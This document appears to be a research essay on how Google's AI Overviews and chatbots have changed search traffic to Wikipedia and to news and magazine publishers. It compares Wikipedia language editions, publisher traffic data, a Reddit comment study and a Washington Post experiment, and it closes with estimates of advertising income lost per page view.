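About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. Until August 2024, almost all its other readers were in countries without AI Overviews. If Americans accounted for the whole loss, a 5% fall in total search visits would mean a 12.5% fall in theirs. And only some of their searches produced a summary. If each summary removed 40% of clicks, Google would have had to show one on about 31% of the American searches that might lead to Wikipedia:

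0.40 (American share) × 0.31 (searches with a summary) × 0.40 (clicks lost) ≈ 0.05

The 31% is higher than the 18% of all searches on which Pew found a summary in March 2025. But people go to Wikipedia to learn things, and informational searches get summaries much more often than searches for a shop or a bank, so 31% is believable, though perhaps a little high for 2024. After the UK and India got AI Overviews in August, more English readers could see them, so a lower rate would have been enough.

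The same arithmetic counts against the 15% estimate. If American readers accounted for the whole drop, their page views would have fallen by about 38%. That would require Google to show a summary on nearly every search that could lead to Wikipedia, and readers who don't come from a search to stop visiting at almost the same rate.

The loss may well be larger now. Germany got AI Overviews in March 2025, so the German comparison covers only the months before that. Google has since extended the summaries to many more countries and searches.

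### How firm is the 5%?

The German and French comparisons give very similar estimates of the loss, but the Japanese estimate is about three times as high. The Japanese comparison ends in July 2024 because Japan got AI Overviews in August. If summaries were the only reason English Wikipedia did worse than the others, all three estimates should be roughly the same, at least over the same months. The gap suggests that Japanese search traffic was changing differently for some other reason.

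The German and French editions could also both skew the estimate in the same direction. Germany hosted football's European Championship in June and July 2024, and Paris hosted the Olympics straight afterwards. If these events sent more Germans and French people than Americans to Wikipedia, the English edition would have looked worse by comparison, and the 5% would be too high.

Five months of earlier data is also too little to show what normally happens in summer. American universities mostly finish teaching in May, the month of the launch, while German ones continue into July. If students are a large part of Wikipedia's audience, English search visits might fall relative to German ones every year at that time. A comparison with the summer of 2023 would show whether they do. People were also taking up chatbots in the same months. If English speakers did so faster than German speakers, the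 estimated effect of AI Overviews would include visits lost to chatbots.

Google objects instead to using search referrals to measure the effect, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026), which reported this in September 2026, after the 5% estimate became public.

Wikimedia's referral figures include other search engines, but Google is dominant enough that this makes little difference. The figures also don't separate clicks on links in AI Overviews from clicks on ordinary results. This is an advantage when measuring Wikipedia's total, which should reflect both the readers the summaries send and those they take away. A counting error could produce the 5% only if it affected English differently from both German and French and began at about the same time as AI Overviews. Referrals are a weaker measure of whether searchers are better off, because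 someone who got the right date from a summary had no need to visit.

### Culture and science

In the February version, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also split the articles into Wikipedia's four broad topics. Page views fell by 19.6% for culture, 16.6% for geography, 9.9% for history and society, and 7.4% for science and technology. They take this as a sign that summaries replace visits most where a short answer is enough. A reader looking up a celebrity may need only a sentence, while one reading about science may still click for detail. This would match the split Google describes between quick facts and longer reading.

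However, these percentages are simply the falls in English page views, with nothing subtracted for the other languages. Other results in the paper make it possible to work out roughly how much the same topics fell in those languages:

| Topic | Fall in English | Approximate fall in the other languages | English relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 19.6% | 12% | 9% lower |
| Geography | 16.6% | 19% | 3% higher |
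| History and society | 9.9% | 10% | About the same |
| Science and technology | 7.4% | 8% | About the same |

Most of the differences between topics therefore also appeared where there were no AI Overviews. Geography seems to have the second-largest loss, but it fell at least as much in the other languages. Only culture still stands out, which fits the idea that short answers replace visits but also fits a seasonal explanation. The months before the rollout included Hollywood's awards season and the end of the American football season, which probably interest English readers more than Japanese or Indonesian ones.

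The figure for science is especially uncertain because a few very popular pages seem to dominate the average. The standard error on the gap between English science articles and those in other languages is 1,028 views a day, compared with 30 for culture. If traffic to those popular pages held steady, the typical science article could have lost much more than 7.4%.

An article's topic is also a poor guide to what its reader wanted. Somebody may open a science article to check the boiling point of ethanol and a culture article to read the history of jazz. The paper's example of a results page with an AI Overview is for the search "e=mc2", and a one-paragraph explanation would satisfy many people who search for that. The October version doesn't split its results by topic, even in its appendices, so the pattern has not been tested on search visits.

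Even with a better split by topic, we couldn't tell whether the missing visitors wanted a fact or the whole article. Many of Wikipedia's long biographies, like the actor's in the invented example, probably get most of their visits from people who want a detail.

### Wikimedia's own count

The Wikimedia Foundation has reported a larger fall than 5%, but using a different measure. In October 2025, it said that human page views were about 8% lower from March to August than in the same months of 2024, according to Cyber Daily's *Wikipedia says AI is hurting traffic* (2025). Marshall Miller, the foundation's senior director of product, blamed generative AI and social media, and especially search engines that answer people directly, often using Wikipedia's content.

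Wikipedia's traffic appeared to be growing until the foundation corrected its figures, which then showed the 8% decline. Storyboard18's *Wikipedia reports 8% fall in human traffic amid rise of AI search* (2025) reports that Miller described the correction in a blog post. In May 2025, the foundation noticed unusually high traffic, mostly from Brazil, that appeared to be human, according to a 404 Media article quoted by FlowingData. The foundation updated its bot detection system and concluded that much of the extra traffic in May and June had come from programs designed to avoid detection, according to heise online's *Wikipedia*.

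The correction may also exaggerate the decline. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* reproduced a Wikimedia chart in which the revised figures begin in April 2025, so the 2024 figures seem to come from the older system. If that system counted some disguised bots as human visitors in 2024, part of the 8% decline comes from better filtering rather than lost readers.

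Whether page views have fallen also depends on the starting year. Wikimedia Movement Insights, the foundation's data team, reported monthly page views across all its projects of 18.1 billion for the year to June 2023, 19.4 billion for the next year and 18.0 billion for the year to June 2025. The 2025 figure is 7% below the year before, but almost the same as in 2023 and higher than the 16.8 billion of 2022.

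Even if the 8% figure is exactly right, it covers every language and every way of reaching Wikipedia, so it can't show how much AI Overviews contributed. Sites like Wikipedia may have started losing some of their traffic before the summaries appeared. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* found that 36 of the 50 largest information sites had less traffic in March 2025 than three years earlier, and AI Overviews had existed for only the last ten months of that period.

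Wikipedia carries no adverts, so it doesn't lose advertising income when people stop visiting. But 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reported Wikipedia's concern that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers to write articles and fewer donors to pay for the site. There is some precedent for the worry about volunteers, since earlier research on Chinese Wikipedia, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite, found that audience size affects how much people contribute.

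The foundation was still worried in summer 2026. At Wikimania, the movement's annual conference, it set out a plan to keep the encyclopedia from disappearing behind chatbots (Claessens, 2026, *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*). Elisabet Carrera, who runs Wikimedia Norway, said the same month that AI search was undermining Wikipedia's model (Teknisk Ukeblad, *KI-søk kan true Wikipedias modell*). A 5% fall in search visits is much milder than her description suggests, but readers who never reach the site can't notice and fix its mistakes.

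## Which kinds of article have lost search visits, and which have kept them?

Wikipedia consists almost entirely of evergreen articles, which stay useful for months or years. News and magazine publishers also have many evergreen articles, such as how-to guides, explainers and product reviews, and search visits to these have fallen sharply since 2024. Reports on the day's events have roughly kept their search visits. Both kinds of article can be short or long, so this difference in traffic is about how long an article stays useful rather than its length.

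### Breaking news and evergreen articles

Define Media Group manages search strategy for large American publishers and analyses their Search Console data, so its figures are counts of clicks and not outside estimates. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover*, gives its results for 15 national and local news brands from November 2024 to early 2026:

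| Visits from Google to | Change |
|---|---|
| Breaking news, through the Discover feed | up 168% |
| Breaking news, through web search | up 2% |
| Breaking news, through Google News | down 7% |
| Homepages | down 19% |
| Evergreen articles | down 40% |
| Topic pages and other landing pages | down 48% |

Google's Discover feed shows people articles on their phones without their typing a search, based partly on what they have searched for before. Visits to breaking news from all of Google's services rose 103%, but nearly all of the gain came from Discover. The figures imply that Discover already supplied about 60% of these visits in November 2024, and about 80% by early 2026. Visits to breaking news from web search only held steady, though that is still far better than a 40% fall.

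Define attributes the difference to search results for breaking news, which still show headlines and usually no summary. MediaPost's *AI Winks At News* quotes two reasons Define suggests for this: language models may be too slow to keep up with a developing story, and Google may not want to risk getting one wrong. Neither reason is permanent, and Carly Steven of the Daily Mail told an interviewer that news would stay immune for only so long, according to Search Engine Land.

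People who reach a newspaper's homepage from Google have usually typed its name, and few searches of that kind had a summary in this period. Homepages still lost 19% of their search visits, so something besides summaries was probably reducing these publishers' search traffic. If it reduced visits to evergreen articles by the same proportion, the rest of their 40% loss would be a further drop of about 26%, caused by summaries and other factors. But homepages may have their own problems, such as readers moving to apps.

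Topic pages lost more search visits than evergreen articles did, which is also odd. A topic page is mostly a list of links to articles, and an AI summary can't replace that list the way it can supply a date. A change in how Google ranks topic pages would explain the loss more easily than AI summaries would.

### What counts as evergreen

In Tobitt's *‘Search isn’t dead, it’s fragmenting’* (2026), Steven gave "Ed Sheeran wife", "Maya Jama boyfriend" and "celebrity net worth" as examples of searches that tend to bring up a summary. All three are searches for facts. Steven also called them historically strong evergreen opportunities, because people keep searching for them for years.

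Define's evergreen group therefore probably contains pages like these as well as explainers and reviews that run to thousands of words. If half of the evergreen visits came from fact lookups, a 40% fall could mean that lookups lost 80% and everything else lost nothing, or that both halves lost 40%. Define sorted the articles by how long they stay useful, rather than by their length or what their visitors wanted. Breaking news has kept its search visits, even though the stories are often only a few hundred words long and a reader can get the main fact from the headline.

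### Guides, reviews and opinion

A finer breakdown comes from Britain. The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body, commissioned a study of eight large publishing groups with 147 websites and 10.8 billion page views. It compares visits from Google search in the first and second quarters of 2025, as Reeves (2026) explains in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*:

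| Kind of article | Change in one quarter |
|---|---|
| Opinion and commentary | up 4% |
| Interviews | up 1% |
| Product reviews | down 1% |
| News reports | down 4% |
| Guides and how-tos | down more than 20% |

This supports Google's account better than Define's figures do. Opinion pieces and interviews are often about current events, which might have protected them. But product reviews and how-to guides both stay relevant for a long time, and only the guides lost many visits. This may be because a few sentences can replace a guide more easily than a tester's review.

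The study compares winter with spring, so seasonal changes in interest may explain some of the differences between subjects. Visits to sport articles rose by 37%, travel by 22%, and health and wellness by 7%, while finance and business fell by 23% and technology by 28%. In early 2026 the search-data firm Sistrix estimated that summaries displaced links to British news sites' health sections 72% of the time, more than for any other subject it examined (Tobitt, 2026, *Health coverage is getting killed by Google AI Overviews*). If summaries were causing the differences between subjects, health should have done worst.

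The time of year better explains some of these changes. People plan summer holidays in spring, and the British deadline for online tax returns is at the end of January, which might explain much of the 52% fall in visits to how-tos about finance and business. Visits to how-tos about food and drink fell by 54%. If a summary reduces visits from a search by 40%, as Agarwal and Sen measured, summaries couldn't have caused that whole fall, even if they had gone from appearing on none of those searches to appearing on all of them.

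Reeves links the overall fall of 7.1% to AI Overviews, citing a test in which summaries cut clicks by 18%. As Reeves describes it in *AOP CRUNCH*, the test seems to have measured what people said they would do. On a page with a summary, 34% of participants said they would click a link, compared with 41% on an ordinary results page. If a summary cuts clicks by 18%, summaries would have had to spread to another 39% of these publishers' searches between winter and spring to cause a 7.1% fall in one quarter. DMG Media found them on only about 14% of the British keywords it tracked in 2025. The AOP's forecast that Google visits will halve by late 2027 assumes the same 7.1% fall every quarter.

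Stuart Forrest of Bauer Media, whose British titles include several motoring magazines, describes a split much closer to Google's. Forrest told Tobitt that pages of car specifications have been badly hit, and wouldn't expect anyone to visit a website for a single number such as the size of a Skoda's boot. Advice on which car to buy has done better, because a summary isn't enough for people about to spend that much money.

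Forrest gave no click figures for either kind of page, and said some specification pages were losing clicks before AI Overviews existed. Bauer also sees some searches where a summary makes no noticeable difference to clicks, and it doesn't know why.

Chris Dicker, who runs the company behind Trusted Reviews, also said that opinion has suffered less. But he listed both explainers and how-tos among the articles that are "just being all eaten up". Explainers can be long, and if Dicker is right, their length hasn't stopped them from losing search visits.

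Reviews are the hardest type to classify. The AOP found them almost unchanged, while Define includes them in a group that fell by 40%. According to Press Gazette, a British publisher of product reviews and "best" lists sees summaries on 30% to 37% of its keywords, and its click-through rate is 25% to 50% lower when one appears. At those rates, it would lose about 8% to 19% of its search visits overall, if the searches were otherwise alike.

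Income from reviews doesn't show whether they have lost search visits either. Commissions from shopping links are growing at People Inc. and falling at Future, another magazine publisher, according to *AI Shopping Is Booming. For Publishers, Is This an Opportunity or Reckoning?* (Katz, 2026). But commissions also depend on what readers buy, and some come from readers who didn't arrive through search.

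### Health, recipes and travel

Health sites seem to have lost a lot of traffic. Healthline's British audience was 48% smaller in March 2026 than a year earlier, the steepest fall of any major news website, according to Tobitt. Index Exchange, which runs a marketplace for online adverts, examined 1,200 publishers during 2025. It reports in *AI's Impact on Publishers* that requests for adverts fell by 40% to 50% in some categories, including health and careers, but by only 7% in news and politics.

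A page makes an advert request when it loads a space for an advert, so a site can make fewer requests by changing its layout. The figures also include visitors who didn't come from search. Index Exchange was promoting news sites to advertisers in the same article, although its result agrees with the others.

People Inc. owns Allrecipes, Investopedia and Verywell Health, so a lot of its content is evergreen. Rijo (2026) reports in *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* that its 19 main sites had 1.61 billion visits in the third quarter of 2026, 26% fewer than a year earlier. The company mainly blames AI search. Its Google traffic had already fallen by 63% over the two years to spring 2026. It hasn't given separate figures for recipes, health and celebrity news, so the losses could be very uneven.

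There is even less evidence on travel. UCLA Anderson Review reports that The Planet D, a travel blog, lost half its traffic in 2024, soon after AI Overviews launched, but a single blog can lose that much for many reasons. The only broader figure, the AOP's 22% rise, is probably seasonal.

### How much whole publishers have lost

Many publishers release only a total for all of their articles. Digital Content Next (DCN), an American trade body, collected figures from 19 member companies for eight weeks in May and June 2025. DCN's chief executive, Kint (2025), reported in *Facts* that the median company got 10% fewer visits from Google search than a year earlier. The median fall was 7% for the 12 news companies and 14% for the seven others.

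The gap fits the pattern of news doing better, but seven companies is a very small sample, and the two groups' worst weeks were almost equally bad (down 16% for news and 17% for the rest). Digiday's headline, *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic*, sounds more alarming because it gives the top of the range in which most losses fell, 1% to 25%.

Chartbeat, which measures traffic on thousands of publishers' sites worldwide, found a much larger fall. Its *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* reports that page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Chartbeat data for the year to November 2025 show a fall of about a third worldwide, 38% in the United States and 17% in Europe.

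Search visits fell most at small publishers, by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, compared with 47% at medium-sized sites and 22% at sites with more than 100,000. Tobitt says these falls happened in 2025, while Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* gives the period as the past two years. One year is more likely, because the whole network lost a third of its Google Search views in one year. That could hardly have happened if large sites, which presumably have most of the page views, had taken two years to lose 22%.

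Similarweb's estimates, which Tobitt also reports, suggest milder losses. They show that visits from Google search to the 40,000 largest websites in the United States fell by 2.5% in 2025. Newspapers lost 11% of their visits from Google search, while a separate category for world news and media gained 4%. Most of these sites are much bigger than Chartbeat's small publishers, which may explain part of the difference.

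By the third quarter of 2026, search supplied 12% of page views at Chartbeat's North American publishers. Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, warns that this share can fall without any loss of search visits if visits from other sources grow.

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, PCMag and the games site IGN, has had the largest recent fall. Its chief executive, Vivek Shah, told analysts in November 2026 that organic visits from Google had fallen by about 37% in a year, after falling by about 23% the year before (Rijo, 2026, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*). Together, the two falls leave Ziff Davis with slightly under half of the organic Google visits it had in 2024.

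Shah also said that its pages had appeared about 2.7 billion times in AI Overviews and AI Mode, almost ten times the number of clicks it got from Google Search. Links in ordinary results also appear far more often than people click them, so the gap is less striking than it sounds.

### How much of this do AI summaries explain?

AI summaries alone can't easily explain the largest falls in search visits. People Inc. reported in November 2026 that AI Overviews appeared on 82% of its searches. Two years before its Google traffic fell 63%, they appeared on almost none. If each summary removed 40% of clicks, an increase from none to 82% would reduce the company's search visits by 33%. If each removed 58%, the loss Ahrefs estimated for pages in first place, visits would fall by 48%, which is still less than 63%.

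AI summaries must already have appeared on many of Ziff Davis's searches in 2025. If their share then rose from 30% to 60%, a 40% loss on each search with a summary would have reduced its visits by about 14%, or 21% at the higher rate of loss. To explain the latest 37% fall at the 40% rate, summaries would have had to spread from almost none of its searches to more than 90% within a year, which is less believable. The expanded summaries that Google introduced in August may also have reduced its clicks.

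The timing of the first losses also suggests other causes. Define's wider group of 64 publishers has lost 42% of its search clicks since AI Overviews launched, beginning with a 16% drop in the second quarter of 2024. AI Overviews were available for only the last seven weeks of that quarter, so to cause the whole drop, they would have had to appear on about three-quarters of these publishers' searches from the first day.

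Changes to Google's rankings are one likely cause. In December 2025, one of Google's core updates, the broad revisions it periodically makes to its ranking systems, made many large publishers less visible in search. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search strategy at the *Telegraph*, told Tobitt that the update hit evergreen articles and shopping recommendations especially. Define's 40% fall includes the weeks after the update, so some of the loss probably comes from lower rankings. Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings* reports that Shah had also complained in 2025 about Google's constant experiments with search.

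Some articles lost visits even though they still ranked well in search. The Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, told the competition regulator that a motoring publisher's top-ranked articles lost 25% of their traffic while the publisher's visibility in search rose by 7%. Another member still ranked on the first page for a search about getting rid of an insect and had a similar number of impressions, but its click-through rate fell from 5.1% to 0.6%. That page may have slipped from near the top of the first page to near the bottom, and the association presumably picked examples that helped its case.

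Chatbots are harder to rule out, because they should hurt the same articles. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of 2,041 Americans who started using chatbots in 2022 and 2023. Their use of search engines eventually fell by 21.7%. They asked search engines far fewer questions but kept using them to find particular websites. Their browsing also shifted away from small sites, while the 500 largest had no clear loss. Either chatbots or AI Overviews could therefore explain why evergreen articles lost more than homepages, and small publishers more than large ones.

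News cycles also distort the comparisons. Many large countries held elections in 2024, and Chartbeat thinks a quieter 2025 helps explain why total page views fell by 6%. The 38% fall in the United States is measured from November 2024, the month of a presidential election. The election may explain part of the gap between the United States and Europe, but summaries could also explain it, since most of the European Union didn't have them until at least March 2025.

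Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, tried to remove other influences on traffic by comparing 30 newspaper sites with 100 large retail sites. They used a computer to search the traffic data for lasting shifts and found one in August 2024. Over the next six months, visits to the newspaper sites fell by 13.2% relative to the retail sites.

But those six months include Christmas shopping, which would make newspapers appear to lose visitors even if they kept them all. The election should have had the opposite effect. The data also cover visits from every source, and people have other reasons to visit fewer websites. Rijo (2026) reports in *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users* that visits to the million largest sites have fallen by 12% since 2022, and that possible causes include apps and unusually heavy web use during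 the pandemic.

Finally, publishers have changed what they produce. People Inc. is moving away from evergreen articles towards new reporting, and Tobitt writes that many other publishers are doing the same. Define counts visits to all of a publisher's evergreen articles together, so the total can fall because the publisher produces fewer new guides or stops updating old ones. Zhao and Berman didn't find that large publishers had begun producing text faster, but they didn't separate guides from news. Counting search visits to the same set of articles over time would show how much of the 40% comes from publishers' own decisions.

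## Do readers still come to long articles, and how do they arrive?

Since AI Overviews launched, nobody seems to have published a study comparing search visits to long and short articles, or to in-depth and superficial ones. The evidence on whether people still come to long articles is therefore indirect.

The closest recent comparison, Ahrefs' *Short vs. Long Content in AI Overviews*, measured the length of 174,048 pages that AI Overviews linked to, but not how many people visited them. Of these pages, 53.4% had fewer than 1,000 words and 16% had more than 2,000. A page's length had almost no correlation with its citation in a summary (0.04). Every page in the sample had a link, so this figure probably describes a page's position among the links, not its chance of getting one. To find out whether Google prefers short pages, we'd also need the lengths of the pages it didn't link to.

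### Reading on phones in 2015

Before AI summaries, long news articles attracted about as many visitors as short ones. In *Long-Form Reading Shows Signs of Life in Our Mobile News World*, a Pew Research Center study, Mitchell, Stocking and Matsa (2016) examined 74,840 articles from 30 news websites. They used phone traffic data for September 2015 from Parse.ly, a web analytics firm. They counted all of one person's visits to an article as a single visit, for a total of 117 million.

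| September 2015, phones only | 101 to 999 words | 1,000 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| Share of articles | 76% | 24% |
| Visits per article | 1,576 | 1,530 |
| Share of visits from search | 10% | 12% |
| Average reading time, all visits | 57 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average reading time, visits from search | 58 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Visits longer than two minutes | 10% | 36% |

By these figures, an average long article got about 184 visits from search and an average short one about 158. The percentages are rounded, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but long articles clearly didn't get fewer search visits than short ones. Search visitors also spent about as long on them as other visitors did. Social media brought many more visits to long articles than search did, accounting for 40% of the total.

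People weren't necessarily looking for long articles. Mitchell and colleagues point out that most people probably don't know how long a story is when they click on it. A quarter of visits to long articles lasted 30 seconds or less, and the true share was higher because the data exclude visits of under six seconds. On articles of 5,000 words or more, the average visit lasted four and a half minutes, enough to read about 1,350 words at the commonly quoted speed of 300 words a minute. Many visitors to long articles therefore already wanted, or settled for, a small part of them.

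The study is a better baseline for news features than for evergreen articles because nearly three-quarters of the visits to long articles began within two days of publication.

### What steady reading time can hide

The reading times in the table are what analytics firms call engaged time. Parse.ly counts the time a visitor spends scrolling, clicking or tapping. It stops counting after 5.5 seconds without activity and resumes when the visitor moves again, so a page left open over lunch adds almost nothing to the average. But if someone reads a screen of text for 20 seconds without touching the phone, Parse.ly leaves out most of that time, so engaged time understates reading.

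Average time per visit also doesn't measure the number of visits. In an invented example, a long article gets 1,000 search visits a month. In 600 of them, the visitor finds a fact and leaves after 20 seconds. In the other 400, the visitor reads for four minutes.

| Illustrative monthly figures | Before summaries | Summaries remove 300 fact lookups | Summaries remove 30% of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
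| Search visits | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Visits by people who read | 400 | 400 | 280 |
| Average engaged time | 108 seconds | 146 seconds | 108 seconds |

Steady average engaged time isn't very reassuring for a publisher if visits are falling, because the article may be losing people who read at length as fast as it loses people who wanted a fact. In the experiment that hid AI Overviews from some users, time on the page also didn't change significantly.

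Average reading time per page also depends on who is visiting. Chartbeat studied word counts and reading time for articles published between 2019 and 2022. The Audiencers' *Is there an optimal article length?* reports that Chartbeat defines loyal readers as people who have visited a site on at least eight of the past 16 days. They read more pages per visit than other people but spend less time on each. As search visitors disappear, loyal readers make up more of the audience, which can hold down the average time per page even if the only visits lost were fact lookups.

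Loyal readers made up the largest share of the audience on articles of 2,500 words or fewer. Longer articles had relatively more new and occasional visitors. If that is still true, a publisher's longest articles depend more than its short ones on people who don't visit regularly and who find them partly through search. A magazine could keep all its subscribers and still lose many of the new readers of its longest articles.

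### Other ways to reach an article

Some routes to publishers' articles have grown as search has shrunk. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* reports that internal traffic, or page views that come from links on the same site, rose from about 38% of page views on news and media sites in 2024 to about 41% from November 2025 onward. "Dark social" visits, which have no recorded source, rose from about 7% of traffic across Chartbeat's network to 10% in January 2026. Many of these visits come from emails, apps and private messages.

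Chartbeat calls this a redistribution of traffic, but a route's share can rise just because search visits fall. Average weekly page views across the network fell from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025. If the shares for news sites held for the whole network, internal page views barely grew, from about 2.90 billion a week to 2.95 billion. Dark social does seem to have grown, from about 0.53 billion to 0.72 billion. These are rough estimates, since the periods don't match exactly.

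Internal traffic can't replace search, because a reader has to reach the site before clicking a link on it. If someone who used to arrive from Google and then open a second article stops coming, the site loses both page views.

The evidence is less encouraging for direct visits, in which people type a site's address or use a bookmark. Axios lists them among the sources that partly offset news sites' search losses, but Chartbeat describes them only as stable. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that direct traffic to publishers had already fallen moderately before May 2024, while search visits held steady. In *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, Clarkson-Bennett (2026) writes that direct visits and searches for publishers' names have been falling for some time, and that AI isn't the root cause.

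This fits a longer trend. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveys news audiences every year for its *Digital News Report*. In the institute's *Our podcast* (2026), the lead author of this year's report says people are continuing to go directly to news organisations less and use third-party platforms more. Publishers of long articles therefore can't assume that readers who stop arriving from Google will come directly instead.

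Losing search visits may eventually reduce other kinds of visits. Agarwal and Sen argue that visits help publishers build direct relationships with readers. Chartbeat found that people who view two pages on a site are 2.75 times more likely to return than people who view one. Some of this difference is surely because people who like a site tend to both read more pages and return. But if finding more to read also makes people return, a drop in first visits from search would eventually leave publishers with fewer regular readers.

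### Do chatbots send people to in-depth articles?

Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled over the year to December 2025, but chatbots still supply less than 1% of page views on Chartbeat's network. Sites on practical subjects get more of these views per article than news sites do. Between January 2024 and early February 2026, home and garden sites averaged 10.6 page views per article from chatbots, health sites 8.6, and science and education sites 8.5, compared with 4.8 for news and media sites.

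Chartbeat's figures for page views per article measure how often people open an article, not how much of it they read. They therefore don't show that AI rewards depth, or that people who follow a chatbot's link to a news story get their answer and leave, as Chartbeat concludes. News sites publish many stories that matter for only a day or two, so their average could be low even if every visitor read to the end. Finance sites, at 3.9 page views per article, and lifestyle sites, at 4.5, averaged even fewer than news sites.

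Judging by the figures, some people who already have an AI answer still seem to want more help with a practical problem, though not necessarily a long article. Chatbots send too few visits to make up for the search visits that evergreen articles have lost.

Surveys suggest that people often click a chatbot's links to check its answer. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* cites the 2026 *Digital News Report*, in which 44% of chatbot users who click through to a source say they do it to verify facts and 43% to check the source. These shares are much higher than for people coming from search engines or social media. Someone checking one claim in a long article may need to read only a paragraph of it.

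Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click from chatbots to sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports 42% from the same survey, but that figure covers only people who use chatbots for news, so the 4% and 42% are compatible. If those people are about a tenth of all respondents, 42% of them is about 4% of everyone. Both figures are self-reported, and people can easily overestimate how often they check a source.

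Some people who want depth may also get it from a chatbot without visiting a publisher's site. According to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), many users ask follow-up questions about the news or have a story explained in simpler terms. Someone who once read a long explainer to understand a war might now ask a chatbot ten questions about it instead.

Chartbeat advises publishers to balance breaking news with more evergreen articles, but many plan to do the opposite. News executives in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey expected to put more effort into original reporting and analysis and less into general service content, such as routine how-to guides. This is a sensible response to evergreen articles losing traffic, but the survey covers executives' expectations rather than readers' behavior. If publishers carry out these plans, total visits to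 investigations could rise simply because there are more of them, so visits per article would be a better test of whether readers still come.

### More comments on Reddit

The most favourable evidence for Google's view comes from Reddit, a site made up of discussion communities called subreddits. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares 70,683 general subreddits with 34,329 adult ones before and after August 15, 2024, when AI Overviews reached six more countries. The adult subreddits provide a comparison because they can appear in ordinary search results, but Google's policy on sexually explicit material prevents AI Overviews from citing them.

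General subreddits had averaged 105.4 comments a day. They gained 12.6 comments a day (12.0%) relative to adult subreddits over the following year. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%, so most of the gain came from additional commenters.

Zhang and colleagues then had a language model sort the subreddits into two groups. Fact-based communities gained 7.7 comments a day, and experience-based ones, such as those for relationship advice, gained 17.6. The researchers argue that a summary can give readers a fact without a visit to the site, but can only draw their attention to a discussion. Google similarly claims that people still click for first-person accounts.

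There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

- **Comments aren't visits.** Most people who read a thread don't comment on it. Reddit could have gained commenters while losing a larger number of silent visitors who wanted a quick answer.
- **The two groups don't match facts and depth.** The model labelled a subreddit fact-based if people could get most of its value just by reading the posts, without the comments. By that rule, a magazine's 8,000-word investigation would be in the fact-based group.
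- **Part of the gain is a decline elsewhere.** General subreddits gained 9.2 comments a day, and adult ones lost 3.4. The 12.6 is the sum of the two. If adult subreddits shrank for their own reasons, the gain is at most 8.7%.
- **The result is sensitive to other trends.** In one of the researchers' own checks, the rise in comments stops being statistically significant if the two groups later drifted apart, for unrelated reasons, by more than 30% of the largest such drift before the rollout.

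Reddit may also be a special case. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that AI Overviews made it more prominent, because the summaries cite it heavily and Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google. That prominence might also explain why even Reddit's fact-based communities gained comments, which we wouldn't expect if summaries replaced visits to sites for facts. A site that already ranked first and now appears below a summary is in a very different position.

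Most of the gain disappeared after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. The estimates imply that it fell from about 17 extra comments a day to between four and five in experience-based communities, and from about eight to five in fact-based ones. Zhang and colleagues think a conversation with AI Mode satisfies people in a way that a fixed summary can't. They note that the decline came soon after the launch, whereas growing trust in AI would probably have reduced commenting gradually.

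But SparkToro found that only 0.34% of American searches led to AI Mode in early 2026, after the study's data end. That seems too few to have removed most of the 12% gain, even if nobody in AI Mode ever clicked a link to Reddit. Something else probably changed at about the same time, and if so, we should also be less confident that AI Overviews caused the original rise.

### AI answers on a newspaper's own site

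A randomised experiment at *The Washington Post* comes closer to measuring article reading. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 people who used the newspaper's own search box between October 1 and November 7, 2024. The site showed 10,922 of them an AI answer, with links to up to five *Post* articles, above the usual results. The others saw only the usual results.

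People who saw AI answers read 18% fewer articles per search. But they searched 29% more often, so each person read about 6% more articles in total. They clicked on ordinary results less often, but they more often clicked on articles cited in the answer or followed one search with another.

So an AI answer can reduce reading per search without reducing reading overall, at least among people who visit a newspaper's website. These visitors are much more like loyal readers than like the strangers who arrive from Google. The results also don't separate long articles from short ones, so people may have done the extra reading in brief news reports. The experiment ran through a presidential election, when people may have had more questions than usual.

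The gain depended entirely on the extra searching, because people read 18% fewer articles per search and would have read 18% fewer overall if they hadn't searched more. Agarwal and Sen found no clear increase in searching when Google showed its summaries. Lee and colleagues point out that any extra searches would happen on Google and might not lead to a publisher. At the *Post*, every follow-up search offered the reader more of the newspaper's own articles.

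## What do lost visits cost publishers, and can they keep their pages out of the summaries?

At typical advertising rates, a website that loses 100,000 page views loses about $900 to $3,100. These rates come from the October 2026 version of Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's Wikipedia study, which used them to show what a similar fall in visits would cost a site with adverts. Wikipedia has none, but at least half of the pages that AI Overviews link to carry adverts.

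They combined four benchmarks from industry reports and earlier research:

| Benchmark | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces for adverts on a page | 5.22 | 5.22 |
| Share of the spaces that get an advert | 75% | 90% |
| Price per thousand adverts shown | $3.28 | $9.37 |
| Share of the price that the publisher keeps | 70% | 70% |
| **Publisher's income per thousand page views** | **$8.99** | **$30.81** |

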